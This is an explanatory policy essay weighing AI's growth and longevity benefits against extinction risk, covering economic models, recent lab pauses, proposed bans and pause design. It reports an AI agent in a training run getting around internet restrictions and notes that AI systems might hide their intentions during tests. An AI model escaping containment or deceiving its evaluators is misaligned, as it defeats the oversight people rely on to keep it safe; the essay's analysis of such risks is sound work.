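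Häggström also suspects that Bostrom has left himself an easy way to deflect criticism, since he can publish conclusions that favour haste and then say they follow only from one moral view. Bostrom told other critics that the person-affecting view may be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers commonly work out one theory at a time. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations. The paper says it does not support any particular policy. But its comparison with surgery comes without that qualification, and a reader could easily take "swift to harbor" as general advice.

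One commenter on the LessWrong edition objected to the 97 percent figure. In Bostrom's simplest model, a gamble with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is exactly as good as a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people and gives the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Most people would find that plan monstrous. Anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the gamble is even worse, because the plan's survivors could have descendants, while the gamble would probably leave nobody alive.

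Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only that launching AI raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97 percent, not that a risk that high is acceptable, although his paper lists the figure under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk". He pointed out that his later models include more of what matters. He also argued that killing people is different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match, and that the plan produces a very unequal outcome. These are good reasons to judge the plan more harshly than the gamble, but they don't explain why a person who cares about humanity's survival should accept the gamble.

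The same commenter then calculated how much a little concern for the future would change the results. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the selfish optimum is to wait 8 months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years and a launch risk of 19 percent. If people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations, leaving about 1,000 years, they could wait 11 years and the risk would fall to 6 percent. In the commenter's version of Bostrom's main table, a sacrifice of that size delayed every launch by at least four years. This is the most useful criticism of the paper because it accepts Bostrom's assumptions about medicine and still reaches a much more cautious conclusion.

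### How much risk can faster growth justify?

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice with consumption in place of lifespan. In Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, society decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but could cause human extinction in any year that it runs. Suppose it raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone. Another year of AI is worth the risk if a 10 percent rise in consumption is worth more than 1 percent of all future well-being. That holds for as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption:

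stop when value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth ÷ risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

What Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death implies that the ratio is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they run out of valuable things to buy while life remains precious. How quickly it rises depends on *γ*, the measure from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of how fast extra consumption loses its value. With a starting ratio of 6, the stopping rule gives these results:

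| *γ* | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

A modest change in *γ* is enough to make a one in three chance of extinction no longer worth accepting. The yearly risk matters just as much. At 2 percent a year, growth divided by risk is 5, below today's ratio of 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of *γ*.

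Longer lives change the answer because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. With *γ* at 2, the figures above imply that even unlimited consumption could make a year of life only about a sixth better, so a person should accept at most a 14 percent chance of death for it. But doubling that person's remaining years, with no extra wealth, would be worth a risk of up to 50 percent if the later years are as good as the earlier ones. In a fuller version of the model, Jones let AI reduce deaths from other causes, and the total risk worth accepting rose greatly.

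The stagnation argument is mostly about growth, but if *γ* is above 1, as several studies suggest, restoring the growth of the 1950s is a weak reason for people in rich countries to risk extinction. A real prospect of much longer and healthier lives is a stronger reason, at least for people who count only their own generation. Extra consumption also benefits people in poor countries far more, so a calculation based on American incomes understates what growth would do for them.

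The simple model favours AI by assuming that consumption stops growing when the AI stops, which is Thiel's "total stagnation", and that pausing cannot make the AI any safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include ordinary growth and safety research. The original results contained a coding error. In the corrected version, from August 2025, the best policy sometimes includes a pause. Like Bostrom, Jones assumes that society can make a single collective decision, which *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, another forum post, calls "a big if".

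### What could a one-year delay buy?

All these calculations require an estimate of how quickly safety research reduces the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asked what a regulator could promise without one. Gan modelled an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, research to make AI more capable, and research to make it safer. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

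The regulator wants to keep the chance of a catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, to at most about 1 percent a month. It also wants no advance to arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival country might otherwise take the lead. The whole period can therefore last at most 30 months.

Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times to get under it. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17 months.

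That seems to leave too little of the 30 months for an 18-month development programme. Gan's solution relies on the growth of computing power, which doubles every six months in the scenario. The company first spends all its computing power on safety, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. A company that starts a year late has four times as much computing power, so it can keep to the original pace with an eighth of it instead of half. It can continue to use the rest for safety work.

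In the most safety-focused version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent even if safety research is only about 70 percent as productive as in Gan's central estimate. If research is as productive as in that estimate, customers lose less under a plan that starts with 7.5 months of safety work, at 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

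On these figures, the delay is well worth it. It cuts the risk by 67 percentage points, while a one-year delay breaks even in lives at about 0.75 points. The two risks are not quite the same, because losing control of AI might not kill everyone. The cost to customers leaves out the effect of any delayed cures, and Gan does not estimate the catastrophe's monetary cost.

But the inputs are opinions. Gan took the 75 percent, the 18 months and the rival's position from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that is unusually worried about AI, and chose the productivity of safety research to fit the group's judgments. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. For someone who puts the starting risk at 10 percent, the same delay would bring a much smaller benefit, but reaching the ceiling would also take only about six months of safety research instead of 17, with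 the other inputs unchanged.

The plan also assumes that what researchers learn from today's systems will protect them from stronger ones. If much of that knowledge goes out of date, they will need either more time or more productive research.

If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan's central estimate, no plan can keep both the danger and the delay within their limits. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, getting under the danger ceiling would take at least 34 months at half the estimated productivity, and nearly six years at a quarter. A regulator who can't rule this out has to decide in advance which limit to break. Strictly limiting the danger would let the delay grow, possibly until a less careful rival took the lead. Reserving a fixed share of computing power for safety would keep the delay predictable, but the danger could be much higher than intended.

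## Can AI be restrained without prolonging stagnation?

Most limits on AI that companies or governments have tried or proposed would block only the building of stronger models and leave existing ones in use. Short limits of this kind cost the economy very little. A limit that lasted for decades, or that covered AI that firms already rely on, would cost far more, and a limit meant to be short can end up lasting much longer.

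### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

When Thiel presents a choice between AI and "total stagnation," he treats technology as a single thing that either advances or doesn't. In a 2002 paper on extinction risks, Nick Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this middle course differential technological development. He doubted that a ban could hold back a feasible technology forever, but thought governments could influence which technologies came first.

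In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors developed this into advice for governments and research funders. They recommended speeding up technologies that make a risky one safer, limit the damage it does, or replace it. For dangerous virus research, that might mean laboratory strains that can't spread between people, sewage monitoring that catches outbreaks early, and computer models that make some experiments unnecessary. None of this requires slower growth, and some of it would increase growth.

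In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. He wanted faster progress on vaccines, air filters and secure software, and was wary of restraints that would concentrate power in a few governments or companies. But he did not think defence would always be enough, so in 2025 he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would run only with weekly permission from several international bodies.

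The main objection to differential development is that general-purpose AI is hard to split into safe and dangerous parts. A model that can design a protein to block a virus has much of the knowledge needed to make the virus more dangerous, and a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests, but it still has the ability to carry them out. Differential development works much better for solar panels and vaccines, which each have a single use.

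One option is to allow AI tools that help people but not AI agents that act alone, though this would be expensive. RAND, an American research organisation, simulated both cases from 2025 to 2045 and found that the economy could grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster with agents. At that rate, allowing only tools for 20 years would leave the economy about half the size it could have been, and doing so for five years would leave it 17 percent smaller. Allowing existing models and restricting only those not yet built would cost less.

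### What recent and proposed limits stop

| Limit | What stops | What continues | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Existing products | 11 days |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | The main training run for its next model | Existing models and smaller-scale research | At least six weeks |
| AI Futures Project's plan | AI more capable than top human experts | Training below a rising ceiling, and wide use of the results | Until about 2040, or longer |
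| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and systems with listed "precursor" traits | AI without those traits | Permanently |

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top AI models because of an accident in which an AI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It was the second pause in two months. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already upgraded its test security after an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, but that the upgrades were insufficient.

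The first pause, in August, stopped one stage of training for two weeks on the models closest to release. It also came with a more lasting burden. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. Even if monitoring covered everything the company did, the delay would be modest, because a company whose computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, would make up a 20 percent overhead in about seven weeks.

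Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, though no accident had prompted the delay. Dario Amodei wrote, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the company wanted time to improve the security guarding the model and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' abilities to projects such as alignment, and that its current models remained available.

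If AI adds one percentage point a year to growth, a six-week delay by every company would make later income about 0.1 percent lower. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which AI makes GDP 32 percent higher by 2030, or roughly 7 points a year over four years. Even then the loss would be only 0.8 percent. The actual cost of Anthropic's delay is smaller still, because its customers can buy from its rivals, but for the same reason one company's delay adds little safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by just two or three days.

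Amodei also wants a law to slow the use of AI to improve AI. As a trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically, that there will be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous systems. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks in total, while the wait proposed for the law would add 12 to 18 months. The longer wait is a serious delay, but customers could still use each new model during it.

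*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because AI will bring great benefits.

### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a much longer restraint, in which the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track down about 98.5 percent of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect. They would then cap AI capabilities and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at the level of top human experts and spend years using AI of that level to work out how to build more powerful systems safely.

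Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". His growth figures support this. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with him, the American economy would grow by about 85 percent a year in 2032–33, and only 8 percent of Americans would have jobs by 2036–37. Countries would have to cap growth at one doubling a year to keep it manageable.

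These figures depend on AI and robots soon being able to do most physical work. If weak links held growth to a few percent a year, the plan's benefits would be far smaller, but postponing superintelligence would also sacrifice less, since superintelligence would face some of the same bottlenecks. The plan would do the most harm if only superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most people, because each year of waiting could then result in up to 62 million avoidable deaths.

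The project's members put the chance that governments will adopt anything like the plan at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks that even if governments did adopt it, there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

### A permanent ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

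The cost depends heavily on which traits are listed. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. If so, firms would lose tools they have built their work around, which would not happen under any of the other limits. A narrower ban that allowed today's models would cost much less at first. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at its present abilities, it would change the economy over about 20 years as much as the internet did. If the boost to growth lasted a decade or two, as Syverson estimates it did for earlier technologies of that importance, the slowdown might not come until the 2040s.

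A ban that covers only large data centres may also fail. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement warned that researchers might find a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted legal restrictions on publishing AI research, and ideally an end to the research itself. A member of the project replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. They would also affect much more than superintelligence, because methods that make a language model more efficient can also improve weather forecasts and drug discovery.

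### A limit that changes with the evidence

A weakness of fixed limits is that whoever sets them knows less than people will know later. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) looks for a rule that accounts for this. In its model, people learn about a technology by using it on a larger scale and by waiting. Expanding use is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays the benefits.

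An invented example shows why the best limit depends on how people learn. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad. At full scale, society gains 10 a year if it is good and loses 20 a year if it is bad. The table shows the average result over two years:

| Policy | If waiting reveals the truth | If only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | −10 | −10 |
| Wait a year, then go to full scale if it is known to be good | 5 | 0 |
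| Use at a tenth of full scale for a year, then expand if good | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Waiting is best if it teaches enough, and starting small is best if enough can be learned only from experience. But a company that suffered only a tenth of the harm would expect to gain 8 by going to full scale at once, more than it would from waiting or starting small.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date the regulator caps the scale of the technology, and the company may choose any scale up to the cap. The regulator sets the cap at the scale she would choose if she ran the technology herself, given everything known by then. The cap can rise after good news from tests or from the passage of time, but it stays where it is after bad news because past expansion is irreversible.

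They prove that this rule gives the best possible guarantee in the worst case:

society's result under the limit ≥ its result if the regulator ran the technology herself

The worst case is a company that knows no more than the regulator. No rule can then do better than the regulator's own best plan, and the speed limit does equally well. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the limit. The model assumes that the company is more willing than society to take risks, so anything that makes the company hold back is a good reason for society to hold back too. The guarantee holds however the company learns and however much more willing it is than society to take risks.

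When the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only one of the rules with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway. That matters for a pause because companies and voters need to believe the limit will rise when the evidence improves.

The guarantee depends on having a good regulator. One who fears being blamed for an accident, but not for a cure that never arrives, will set the cap too low, and the theorem does not correct for this. The model also has only one company and no foreign rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now looks premature, since more powerful systems have not yet caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal.

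The AI Futures Project's ceiling is the closest of the limits above to this design. Amodei's waiting periods are simpler to enforce, but they don't change based on what people learn during them.

### Could growth recover without frontier AI?

Restraining AI would sacrifice less growth if governments could speed up growth in other ways. Economists have suggested several, and the best-known estimate concerns housing. Strict planning rules in productive cities keep homes scarce and expensive, which leaves many workers living where they produce and earn less. In 2019 the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti calculated that if New York, San Francisco and San Jose had regulated housing like the median American city, growth between 1964 and 2009 would have been 36 percent faster and GDP in 2009 would have been 3.7 percent higher.

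Bryan Caplan noticed in 2021 that the two figures didn't match. Output per worker had grown by about 0.8 percent a year, so 36 percent faster growth means an extra 0.29 points a year. Over 45 years that compounds to:

e^(0.0029 × 45) ≈ 1.14

GDP would therefore have been 14 percent higher, nearly four times the published gain, and Hsieh and Moretti accepted the correction. An extra 0.29 points would reverse about a quarter of the post-1970 slowdown. But the economist Brian Greaney later reported further errors in how Hsieh and Moretti applied their model, and found much smaller gains after fixing them. Housing reform would still make homes cheaper, but its effect on national growth is very uncertain.

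Faster permits would help energy in particular. Full environmental reviews by American federal agencies averaged four and a half years in the 2010s. By the end of 2023, developers had asked to connect more than twice as much generating capacity to the grid as the country had. Many of those projects were speculative, but viable ones also waited years for a connection. Quicker approval of power lines and new plants would lower electricity prices, though electricity is too small a share of spending for this alone to change national growth much.

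Public research may do more for growth. The economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimated in 2023 that government-funded research accounted for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the growth in American business's total factor productivity since the Second World War. Federal research spending fell from nearly 2 percent of GDP in the mid-1960s to under 1 percent. Restoring it would counter stagnation directly, but the benefits take about a decade to appear, and each extra dollar will buy less than it used to if ideas are getting harder to find.

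Together, these reforms could plausibly recover some of the lost growth, but probably not all. Opponents, such as homeowners who don't want more building nearby, have blocked many of them for decades. Still, the reforms are worth pursuing whether or not governments restrain AI. They would also ease the physical bottlenecks that advanced AI will face, so a government that carried them out during a pause would lose less growth and gain more afterwards.

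### When a temporary limit doesn't end

The strongest worry about a pause is that it might never end. In the opening illustration, a five-year delay to AI left income 6 percent lower after a century, and a permanent halt left it 69 percent lower. If there is a one in ten chance that a five-year pause becomes permanent, the expected loss is:

0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 69% ≈ 12%

So a modest risk of permanence doubles the expected loss. Some supporters of a slowdown share this concern. Astral Codex Ten, which endorses the plan for 2040, warns that holding back technology too much can trap a civilisation in pessimism and "zero-sum thinking".

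Limits last partly because officials answer for the disasters they allow, while few people notice the benefits they prevent. Workers whose jobs a pause protects will also fight to keep it, and the companies that would have grown without it may not exist to oppose it. The pause may also depend on a condition that nobody can meet. The 2023 letter said that companies should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive, but a cautious regulator could always ask for more confidence. Kokotajlo's plan likewise lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers can't solve alignment.

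A pause on AI is much less likely to become permanent if it expires unless a majority votes to renew it. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, with a review due by 1990. The suspension is still in force, partly because ending it takes a three-quarters majority. Many people are glad it has lasted, but it shows that when governments disagree, the voting rule can decide whether a limit continues.

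An expiry date does not by itself ensure that a restriction ends. In the early 1980s the US Congress began banning new oil drilling off much of the American coast through one-year budget laws, and it renewed the ban every year until 2008. Requiring a separate public vote on renewal, held after officials publish their evidence, would make routine renewal harder.

The effect of a restraint also depends on what it forbids. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so a company that designed a quieter aircraft still could not fly it at full speed over land. President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the rule in 2025. An AI law that bans training above a fixed amount of computing power could become just as outdated, blocking harmless systems as computing gets cheaper and missing dangerous ones that need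 less of it. Limits based on what a system can do would stay relevant longer, though they are harder to enforce before the system exists.

Biologists managed a temporary halt well. In July 1974 leading scientists called for a stop to certain experiments that combined genes from different species. Seven months later, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Regulators then relaxed the rules as evidence of safety grew. But the scientists could test whether modified bacteria survived outside a laboratory, whereas an AI system might hide its intentions during a test.

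Pauses can also end too early, because international agreements often collapse. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and predicts that a deal on AI would last decades at most. An early collapse could leave the world worse off than if it had never paused. Kokotajlo warns that companies would keep adding chips during a pause, so a race that resumed afterwards might use 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. He therefore wants governments to respond to a failed agreement by destroying the data centres built since it was made, which would waste an enormous investment.

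It is hard to choose between ending a pause on a fixed date and ending it when a condition is met. Nobody yet has a test that reliably shows whether a highly capable system is deceiving its developers, so a pause that ended only when a system passed one would have no foreseeable end. A pause with a fixed end date could expire before anyone had made the technology safe. As a compromise, the pause could lapse after, say, two years unless governments vote to renew it and publish the specific dangers that researchers have not yet ruled out. Governments could still renew it for bad reasons, but they would have to defend those reasons in public each time.
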